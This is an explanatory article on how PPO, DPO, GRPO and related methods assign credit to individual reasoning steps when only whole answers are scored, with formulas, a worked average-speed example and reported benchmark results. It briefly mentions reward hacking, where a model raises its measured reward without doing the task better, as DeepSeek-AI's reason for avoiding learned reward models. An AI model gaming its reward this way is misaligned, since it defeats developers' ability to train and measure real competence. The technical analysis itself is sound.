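# Limits of whole-trajectory reward in PPO and DPO for teaching multi-step reasoning

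## What do PPO and DPO optimise when they train a model to reason?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are methods for adjusting a language model after it has learned to predict text. Developers use them to make answers more helpful and to make models better at problems that take several steps, such as a mathematical word problem or a coding task. PPO is a general algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a numerical reward for the results. DPO is a newer method designed for language models. It trains the model on pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better, rather than by trial and error.

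In their usual form, PPO and DPO both learn from feedback on complete answers. However long a solution is, the feedback is either a single score for the whole solution or a judgement that it is better than another one. Neither shows which line went wrong. Working out how much each step contributed to the final result is called credit assignment. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trace the problem back to a 1961 paper by Minsky and attribute the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward, during which much else happens.

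### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the text. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in the terms of reinforcement learning. The policy is the model, viewed as a rule that assigns those probabilities. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus all tokens so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token $y_t$, and the next state is the old text with that token appended. A trajectory is everything the model generates for one problem, from the first token to the final answer.

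The reward arrives only when the model stops. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, this outcome reward is

$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = R(x,y).$$

A process reward, by contrast, scores each step of a solution separately. A step here is a unit that someone could judge by itself, such as one line of a derivation. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write this reward as $r_t = r^p(x, y_{\le t})$ at the last token of each step and zero everywhere else. The scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a second network trained to grade steps.

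The amount of text one outcome reward has to cover depends on the problem. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, Zhang (2026) gives lengths of about 500 tokens for a grade-school word problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics.

### The shared objective

PPO and DPO look very different in code, but in training from human preferences they aim at the same target. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from the objective that developers were already maximising with PPO:

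$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's complete answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps because a learned scorer is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and because a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

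This objective has an exact solution, which earlier work had found and which DPO exploits. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each complete answer and multiplies it by $\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescales so that everything adds up to one. For any two answers to the same problem it follows that

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\; e^{(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

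With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that scores one point higher than another has its odds relative to that answer multiplied by about 7.4. Two answers with equal scores keep the odds they had before training. If the score depends only on the final answer, a sound derivation and a lucky guess score the same, so the ideal policy favours the derivation on that problem no more than the model did before training. Good steps are still rewarded indirectly, because they lead to right answers more often, but in practice it is difficult to identify them from a limited number of scored attempts.

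### Two routes from human comparisons

The longer route uses a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns one number. *InstructGPT*, OpenAI's 2022 family of instruction-following models, made this method standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations, which the developers used to fine-tune GPT-3. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the developers trained the reward model on all of them together.

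Turning pairs into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero between the scores gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of one gives 73%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The labels are noisy, as the *InstructGPT* contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

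In the last stage, the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected and lowers the rest. PPO is called "proximal" because it limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

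The drift penalty enters token by token. In the set-up of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which is the common one, the reward at each token is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|s_t)} \quad\text{plus } R(x,y) \text{ if } t = T.$$

PPO receives a signal before the end of the answer, but that signal does not measure the quality of the reasoning. A token in a faulty line incurs no extra penalty if the reference model would have written it with the same probability.

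DPO takes the shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues turned the exact solution around: if the best policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the best policy. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, it equals

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

DPO's implicit reward for an answer is high if the trained model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. The full reward also includes a term that is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The language model can therefore be fitted directly to human choices without a separate reward model, and it does not need to generate new answers during training.

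DPO takes much less compute than PPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), a detailed account of training an open family of models, reports that a PPO run on preferences took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO's average scores were also slightly lower. The team used DPO for preferences and kept PPO mainly for tasks with checkable answers. Rafailov and colleagues originally tested DPO on controlling the sentiment of texts, on summaries and on dialogue, but not on reasoning, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A reader can judge a summary as a whole without losing much, but a proof needs closer checking because one false line can invalidate it.

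PPO and DPO also differ in what they treat as an action. PPO treats each token as an action, even though its main reward is for the whole answer. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call this an interesting contradiction. DPO's original derivation treats the whole answer as a single action. *From r to Q* shows that DPO can also be derived token by token, so the difference is not absolute.

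### From human judgement to an automatic check

Mathematics and programming offer something that summaries do not: a computer can often tell whether the result is right. *Tulu 3* gave the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to training that replaces the reward model with such a check. The objective stays as it was, drift penalty included. Only the score changes:

$$R(x,y) = \alpha \ \text{ if the final answer is correct, } \ 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

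PPO training, with $\alpha$ set to 10, used roughly 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions where a program could check whether the model had complied. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, which contains harder competition problems. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K. Adding a reward model's scores to the reward from these checks made the results noisier and did not improve them.

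Much larger gains followed in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model with no prior fine-tuning on worked solutions, rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but not constraining what the reasoning contained. The training used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several solutions to the same problem and gives every token in a solution the same advantage. Accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which shows that whole-trajectory reward can teach a great deal, even if it fails to teach some things.

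DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models to train reasoning, whether they graded whole answers or individual reasoning steps. It gave the reason as reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the task better. It later used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

Checked answers can also provide preference pairs for DPO, in which a solution that reaches the right result is preferred to one that doesn't. With either method, the check removes most of the doubt about whether the answer is right, but the feedback is still only one number or one verdict per solution.

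### Value, advantage and the critic

To talk about single steps at all, one needs a measure of how well a half-finished solution is going. The value of a state is the expected final reward if the current policy carries on from there:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y) \mid s_t].$$

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and leaving the drift penalty aside, the value is just the chance of success. The advantage of a token or step is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average at that point. Since appending a token leads to exactly one next state, the advantage is a simple difference:

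$$A(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

For every token before the last, $r_t$ is zero, so the advantage is the change in the chance of success. The value after the last token is zero, so the advantage of that token is the reward minus the chance of success just before it. The advantage averages to zero over the tokens the policy might have chosen, weighted by their probabilities, so a token has a positive advantage only if it leads to a better chance of success than the policy's average at that point.

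Nobody knows the true values during training. PPO therefore trains a second network, the critic or value network, to predict them. Its loss is the average squared gap between prediction and result,

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t)^2\big],$$

where $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from point $t$ onwards. Under a pure outcome reward $G_t$ equals $R(x,y)$ at every point of the solution. A promising half-solution that later fails hands the critic a target of zero all the way through, and only other attempts that pass through similar states can correct the impression.

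### A worked example: average speed

Suppose a model is asked for the average speed of a car that drives for 2 hours at 60 km/h and then covers 30 km at 15 km/h. The first part is 120 km long and the second takes 2 hours, so the car covers 150 km in 4 hours, and its average speed is 37.5 km/h. The model instead writes the five steps below and gets 30 km/h. The chances of eventual success are invented for illustration.

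| Step | What the model writes | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the data of the problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Average speed is total distance over total time | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 3 | The second part takes 30/15 = 3 hours | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 | In total 150 km and 5 hours | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | The answer is 150/5 = 30 km/h | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

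Step 3 contains the only mistake and is the main reason the solution failed. Training should still reinforce step 2, because there the model chose a plan that it usually carries out correctly.

The remaining rows show that advantage does not measure correctness. Step 1 is correct but has zero advantage, because the model would have done something equally useful anyway. Step 5 divides correctly but has an advantage of −0.1, because it removes the last chance to go back and notice the earlier mistake. The figures also depend on the policy. A model that habitually rechecks its arithmetic might still have a 0.6 chance of success after Step 3, in which case the same mistake would have an advantage of −0.2. Zhang makes the general point that changing either the alternative action used for comparison or the policy that finishes the solution changes what "credit" means.

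The five advantages add up to −0.5, and they have to. Each step's "after" is the next step's "before", so in the sum everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_t A(s_t,a_t) = R(x,y) - V(s_1) = 0 - 0.5 = -0.5.$$

Schulman and colleagues use this telescoping sum in their work on estimating advantages. With whole-trajectory feedback, the starting chance and the final result determine the total of −0.5 but not how to divide it among the steps. Assigning −0.1 to every step fits the outcome just as well as the table does.

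A model can also get the right answer to this problem with a method that is wrong in general. Averaging the two speeds gives (60 + 15)/2 = 37.5, which is correct here only because both parts of the trip last two hours. An automatic check of the answer would give that solution full marks.

The steps in a real solution can matter as unequally as those in the invented one. Kazemnejad and colleagues took a solution that a model had written and estimated its chance of success after each step. Only the second step mattered, and after it the model always finished correctly. Across a sample of problems from MATH, most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all. A method that spreads the final score evenly over such a solution will assign most of the credit or blame to steps that made hardly any difference.

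## How does PPO divide one final score among the steps?

PPO uses a critic to avoid spreading the final score evenly across the steps. When the critic's prediction of that score rises or falls after a token, PPO can credit or blame that token. With perfect predictions, PPO could find the mistake in the average-speed problem from one failed attempt, but the critics developers train in practice are much less accurate.

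### The clipped objective

Once the model has written a batch of solutions, PPO updates the policy by maximising

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Here $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the token's advantage, and $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Suppose the model chose a token that had a probability of 0.10. If the token's advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops improving the objective at 0.08. Taking the minimum removes the clipping when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. For example, if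 the token has a positive advantage but its probability has dropped to 0.05, raising the probability still improves the objective.

The limit is important for stability. On seven simulated robot tasks, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* reports an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without a limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

At the start of an update, every $\rho_t$ is 1, and PPO pushes each token's log-probability up or down in proportion to $\hat A_t$. The final score enters only through $\hat A_t$, so the way PPO estimates advantages, not clipping, determines how that score is divided among the steps.

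### The one-step error and lambda

Putting the critic's predictions $V_\phi$ in place of the true values in the formula for the advantage gives the one-step error, or temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t).$$

This estimate is only as good as two neighbouring predictions. To depend less on the critic, one can add up the errors of $k$ tokens in a row. The predictions in between cancel, which leaves

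$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = r_t + \dots + r_{t+k-1} + V_\phi(s_{t+k}) - V_\phi(s_t).$$

The larger $k$ is, the more the estimate reflects what actually happened in the rest of the solution. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), an older formula that Schulman and colleagues named and analysed, avoids choosing one $k$. It averages all these estimates, giving the $k$-th a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, and the average simplifies to

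$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The original version also has a discount factor for later rewards, which developers of language models normally set to 1.

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is just the one-step error. With $\lambda = 1$, all predictions cancel except the first, and under a pure outcome reward the advantage becomes $R(x,y) - V_\phi(s_t)$, the final score minus the prediction made just before the token.

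Choosing $\lambda$ means trading noise against bias. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimates point the policy in the right direction on average, however bad the critic is, because the subtracted prediction depends only on the text before the token and so shifts the estimates for all possible next tokens equally. But these estimates are noisy, because everything that happens later in the solution counts for or against the token. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the noise but lets the critic's mistakes bias the update. A perfect critic would cause no bias at any $\lambda$. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, because more samples average out noise, whereas a biased estimate can lead training to a poor policy no matter how many samples it uses.

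### The average-speed problem with a perfect critic

In the failed solution to the average-speed problem, the chances of success before each of the five steps were 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the final reward was 0. We assume that a critic predicts exactly these values and that each step is one action.

| Step | What the model writes | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, λ = 0.95 | PPO, λ = 0 | GRPO, unscaled |
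|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the data | −0.5 | −0.43 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | Average speed is total distance over total time | −0.5 | −0.45 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 30/15 = 3 hours (the mistake) | −0.8 | −0.79 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 150 km and 5 hours | −0.1 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 150/5 = 30 km/h | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

With $\lambda = 1$, step 2 gets an advantage of −0.5, so this sample makes the right plan less likely. Other samples correct for this, because four out of five continuations from that point succeed and each gives step 2 an advantage of +0.5, so the average is the true +0.3. But that takes several attempts that share the same beginning, and a model seldom writes the same long beginning twice. With $\lambda = 0$, this one failed attempt gives every step its true advantage, because the critic adds information it has learned from other solutions.

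The columns for 0.95 and 1 are nearly the same only because the table counts a whole step as one action. In a real run, $\lambda$ applies per token. If the mistake comes 20 tokens after the token that settles the plan, its effect on that earlier token is multiplied by $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. Step 2 then ends up slightly positive, at roughly +0.04. The same $\lambda$ can therefore reward or penalise a good step depending on how many tokens the model writes before the mistake.

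GRPO, which has no critic, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward. If half the group succeeds, every token of a failed solution gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, including those in correct steps. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 here, so each token gets −1. The advantage therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the model. For a success rate of $p$, *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives an advantage of about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for right answers and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, a failure gets −3 and a success gets +0.33.

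At the first token, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and unscaled GRPO agree, since both subtract the chance of success at the start. Later, PPO subtracts 0.8 at the mistake and 0.1 once the solution is nearly lost, while GRPO still subtracts 0.5. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, point out that the group average estimates the value only at the prompt and becomes increasingly inaccurate for later tokens. They introduced a form of $\lambda$-weighting into GRPO without adding a critic and gained about 3 points on average over five mathematics tests. Their weights depend on a token's position, not its content, so the gain does not show that training identified the faulty steps.

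GRPO is attractive mainly because it doesn't need a critic network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic and the data needed to train it use 112 GB of GPU memory, according to Kazemnejad and colleagues.

### How good are real critics?

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested whether the critic is useful enough to justify the memory it uses. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B, an open mathematics model, with PPO on the MATH problems. They estimated the true value of each step by having the policy finish the solution 256 times from that step and calculating the share of correct endings. The standard error of each estimate is at most about 0.03.

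A prediction counted as accurate if it came within 0.05 of the true value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training. Measurement error accounts for some of the misses, since even a perfect critic would be marked wrong about one time in nine where the true value is 0.5. But many errors were far larger, and the critic often gave high values to solutions with almost no chance of success and low values to promising ones.

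The next test is closer to what credit assignment requires. Kazemnejad and colleagues had the policy propose five possible next steps from a given point in a solution, then checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest true value. For most of the training, the critic did hardly better than random guessing, which succeeds one time in five. The test is hard because most steps change the value little and the five candidates may be nearly equal, but value estimates from fresh rollouts identified the best step with high accuracy.

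The critic's errors also grew as the solution progressed. The proposed explanation is that early steps resemble those in the training data, so the critic can rely on memorisation, while later steps vary more and require it to generalise.

Nothing in the usual training statistics would have given this away. Developers commonly monitor explained variance, which compares a critic's squared errors with those of always guessing the average:

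$$1 - \frac{\sum (v-\hat v)^2}{\sum (v-\bar v)^2}.$$

Explained variance is 0 for a useless critic and 1 for a perfect one. The critics in these experiments scored between 0.7 and 0.9, but even scores this high are compatible with large errors. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.4, an explained variance of 0.8 still allows a typical error of 0.18, more than three times the 0.05 tolerance. A critic can also get most of its score from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which does not help in choosing between two next steps on the same problem.

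Wang, Li and colleagues studied much longer solutions, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and found what they call a tail effect. They plotted the critic's predictions along right and wrong solutions to ten randomly chosen problems. The curves overlapped for nearly all of the reasoning and separated only near the end. The evidence is plots with no summary statistic, but the pattern recurs across the ten problems.

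This can be consistent with the critic's errors growing over the course of a solution. As a solution proceeds, its true chance of success tends to move towards 0 or 1, so a critic that keeps predicting a value near the middle gets less accurate until the answer reveals the outcome.

Suppose a late critic predicts 0.5 before every step of the average-speed problem, so the failure shows up only in the final reward. With $\lambda = 1$, all five steps get an advantage of −0.5, the same as under GRPO. With $\lambda = 0$, the first four steps get 0 and step 5 gets −0.5, even though its division was correct.

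This may be why Kazemnejad and colleagues, who tried values of $\lambda$ between 0.95 and 1, got their best PPO results with $\lambda = 1$. At that setting a bad critic cannot bias the updates, but the critic can also do little to locate errors.

### Why PPO collapsed on long solutions

Long solutions led to a more serious problem than imprecise credit. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe training runs at ByteDance in which PPO made the model worse. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) Soon after training began, solutions became much shorter and scores on AIME problems fell. The automatic check scored only the final answer and did not favor short solutions, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

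Yuan and colleagues traced the loss of long reasoning to how the critic was initialised. Developers often initialise the critic as a copy of a reward model, since both networks read text and return a number. But a reward model is trained to score finished answers. It tends to give partial answers low scores, and the earlier the answer is cut off, the lower the score. As a critic, it therefore predicts values that rise along a solution regardless of quality. Each small rise is a positive one-step error, and GAE adds up the errors that follow a token, so early tokens receive more undeserved credit than late ones. In their account, the policy then came to favour text that belongs near the start of a solution, and the long reasoning disappeared.

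The remedy is to train the critic before the policy. The policy was frozen while it wrote solutions, and the critic was trained on their actual final rewards. After 50 steps of this pretraining and then 100 steps of PPO, the AIME score was 20.6%. It was 30.1% with 100 steps of pretraining and 25.1% with 150.

A second problem is the usual value of $\lambda$, 0.95, which comes from robot simulations and video games, where rewards arrive throughout. When the only reward arrives at the end, its direct weight is multiplied by $\lambda$ for each token further back. A hundred tokens before the end, that weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006.

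This harms the critic's training most. In many implementations, the critic's target is its old prediction plus the estimated advantage. At $\lambda = 1$, this sum is the final reward. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the target for a token more than about a hundred tokens from the end consists almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions, which may be wrong. Yuan and colleagues therefore train the critic with $\lambda = 1$, so that it learns from real outcomes, and the policy with a lower value to limit noise.

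PPO with both repairs is called value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with up to 8,000 tokens of context, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, GRPO reached 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. VC-PPO beat GRPO only on the competition problems, which resembled most of the training data. On graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored slightly higher, 49.4% to 48.8%.

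The policy's $\lambda$ made a large difference once the critic had proper training:

| λ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

At 0.95, the final reward has almost no direct influence on tokens more than a hundred places from the end, so anything the policy learned about the earlier parts of a long solution came through the critic. This setting beat using the raw outcome by 12 points, which suggests that the repaired critic carried useful information about the middle of solutions. But Yuan and colleagues did not check the critic's values against rollouts, so it is unclear how well it ranks individual steps.

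They claim to prove that any critic can be used with any policy $\lambda$ without adding bias, but this contradicts the earlier analysis by Schulman and colleagues, which is correct. The critic's prediction at the token itself drops out on average, but when $\lambda$ is below 1, the estimate also includes predictions for later points, and errors in those predictions bias it. Training the critic on real outcomes reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

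### A lambda that depends on length

A month later much the same team published a more elaborate version. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, argue that no single $\lambda$ suits both short and long solutions, and set the policy's value for a solution of $l$ tokens to

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

The weights in GAE sum to $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly the number of future tokens the estimate covers. At a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, this is 20 tokens. Under VAPO's rule, it is always 5% of the solution's length, or 50 tokens out of 1,000 and 500 out of 10,000. The final reward's direct weight at the first token is still only about $e^{-20}$, whatever the length, so VAPO also relies on its critic for most of a solution.

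VAPO keeps both repairs from VC-PPO and adds four further changes. It loosens the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. It gives every token in a batch equal weight, where the older practice of averaging within each solution first had played down long ones. It adds some direct imitation of correct solutions, and it samples 16 solutions for each of 512 problems instead of one for each of 8,192. Removing one change at a time from the same Qwen model gave these scores on AIME 2024:

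| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the looser clipping limit | 46 |
| VAPO without equal token weights | 53 |
| VAPO without imitation of correct solutions | 54 |
| VAPO without repeated sampling | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The three removals that lowered the score most all involve the critic or how PPO uses it. GRPO had reached 47 on the same base model, and DAPO, a refined variant of GRPO that also has no critic, had reached 50. Three VAPO runs all peaked at 60 to 61, so luck is unlikely to explain the lead. Better credit assignment explains only part of it, though, because VAPO also imitates correct solutions. Without this imitation, its lead over DAPO shrinks from 10 points to 4.

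### One value per problem

Wang, Li and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the failures of token-level critics. In their view GRPO works because it treats the whole solution as one action, and PPO should do likewise. Their sequence-level PPO, or SPPO, keeps a critic but asks it for only one number, the chance that the policy will solve the problem. Every token then receives the same advantage,

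$$A = R(x,y) - V_\phi(x).$$

In the average-speed problem, every step gets −0.5, the same as in GRPO before scaling. SPPO uses less computation because it needs only one solution, while GRPO needs a group of them, eight in these experiments, to estimate the chance of success. SPPO matched GRPO's best performance and trained 5.9 times as fast.

Predicting difficulty is also an easier job than judging half-finished reasoning, though the critic was far from exact. Over 200 problems its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the policy's actual success rate, and they bunched towards the middle: around 0.5 for problems the model almost never solved and 0.8 for those it almost always did. A small network was enough. The average scores over five mathematics benchmarks, for models that already had training in long reasoning, were:

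| Method | 1.5-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| GRPO | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO with a 1.5-billion critic | – | 58.56 |

GRPO and SPPO differ by about a point, which is too little to rank them. SPPO's lead over PPO on the smaller model is larger, and it did not come from the new loss SPPO uses to train its critic. With the same loss, token-level PPO's scores fell, and the experimenters stopped the run after 500 steps.

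These results are weaker evidence against step-level credit than they appear. The paper attributes PPO's instability partly to bias from GAE, but its PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, where GAE has no such bias. The same setting lowered VC-PPO's AIME score by 12 points. With $\lambda = 1$ and a critic that distinguishes correct from incorrect solutions only near the end, nearly every token in a solution gets the same advantage. The comparison was therefore largely between two forms of near-uniform credit, and it did not include a critic with VAPO's repairs.

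## Can DPO learn which step was wrong from pairs of whole answers?

DPO has no critic, so it is not affected by a critic's errors on half-finished solutions, but it also has no estimate of how well a solution is going. It trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, with the faulty step unmarked. How much a pair reveals about the mistake depends largely on how much text the two solutions share.

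### The loss and its gradient

DPO puts the gap between the two implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

The gradient, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in the original DPO paper, shows what happens to each answer. For one pair, an update moves the model's parameters in the direction

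$$\beta\,\omega\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l|x)\big], \qquad \omega = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big).$$

The weight $\omega$ is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and $\omega$ is 0.5. It falls to 0.12 when the chosen answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, and rises to 0.88 when the rejected answer's is higher by 2. In practice, a version of DPO without this weight could make the model degenerate.

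The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so DPO's update gives every token of the chosen answer the coefficient $+\omega$ and every token of the rejected answer the coefficient $-\omega$. PPO's update has the same form at the start of a batch, but each token's coefficient is its own estimated advantage. DPO in effect uses one advantage for a whole answer, much as GRPO does.

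DPO applies the same coefficient to every token in an answer, but some tokens' probabilities change more than others. If the model already gives a token a probability of 99%, the gradient at that position is close to zero. The gradient is larger where the model is less sure of the token, whether or not the token is right.

### The average-speed problem as a preference pair

In the failed solution to the average-speed problem, the model had a good plan in step 2 but wrote 30/15 = 3 in step 3 and ended with 30 km/h. Suppose the chosen solution in the pair begins with the same words but writes 30/15 = 2 and ends with 37.5 km/h. The gradients from the shared text are equal and opposite for the two solutions and cancel, so DPO learns only from the text starting at the digit where they first differ.

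Suppose instead that the model wrote the correct solution in a separate attempt and phrased everything differently. The correct solution opens with "divide the whole distance by the whole time", while the failed one opens with "average speed is total distance over total time". No terms cancel, so DPO makes the failed solution's statement of the plan less likely even though the plan is correct. The table gives the coefficients for the failed solution at the start of training, without the factor $\beta$.

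| Step | What the model writes | True advantage | DPO, shared opening | DPO, separate wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the data | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | Average speed is total distance over total time | +0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 30/15 = 3 hours (the mistake) | −0.7 | −0.5 from the wrong digit on | −0.5 |
| 4 | 150 km and 5 hours | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 150/5 = 30 km/h | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

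Even the shared opening shows only where the reasoning first goes wrong. Steps 4 and 5 add and divide correctly using the wrong number of hours, but DPO penalizes them as heavily as the mistake itself. It also gives step 2 no credit for being a good plan.

Different wording does less damage when there are many pairs. The model solves this problem half the time overall and 80% of the time after choosing the plan in step 2. The plan therefore appears four times as often in right solutions as in wrong ones, so over many pairs DPO raises the plan's probability more than it lowers it. This helps only if the model treats different phrasings of the plan as the same. Otherwise, each phrasing needs its own set of right and wrong solutions.

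### DPO token by token

The gradient makes DPO look incapable of telling steps apart, but in *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that a fully trained model can do it. They start from a reward for every token and assume that people prefer the answer with the higher total, again according to the Bradley–Terry formula. For the policy that is optimal under these rewards and the drift penalty, each token satisfies

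$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t),$$

where $V^*$ is the value under that optimal policy, with the drift penalty included. The right-hand side is the token's advantage. Adding up over an answer, the values in between cancel and only the value at the prompt remains. Both answers in a pair start from the same prompt, so that value cancels too, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

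The same formula shows how a model could learn about steps from a reward that arrives only at the end. With one point for a right answer, the optimal value works out as

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big),$$

where $p$ is the reference model's chance of success from that point. If the reference model has the chances assumed for the average-speed problem and $\beta$ is 1, the ideal log-ratios for the five steps are 0, +0.24, −0.71, 0 and −0.16. This is almost exactly the pattern of the true advantages. An ideal DPO model would make the good plan more likely and the mistake much less likely, even though nobody had graded either step.

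Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratios can represent any per-token reward, up to shaping. Shaping adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward, for some function $\Phi$ of the text so far. It moves reward between earlier and later tokens without changing which policy is best. A penalty at the mistake and the same penalty at the final answer can be equivalent up to shaping, and comparisons of whole answers cannot distinguish them.

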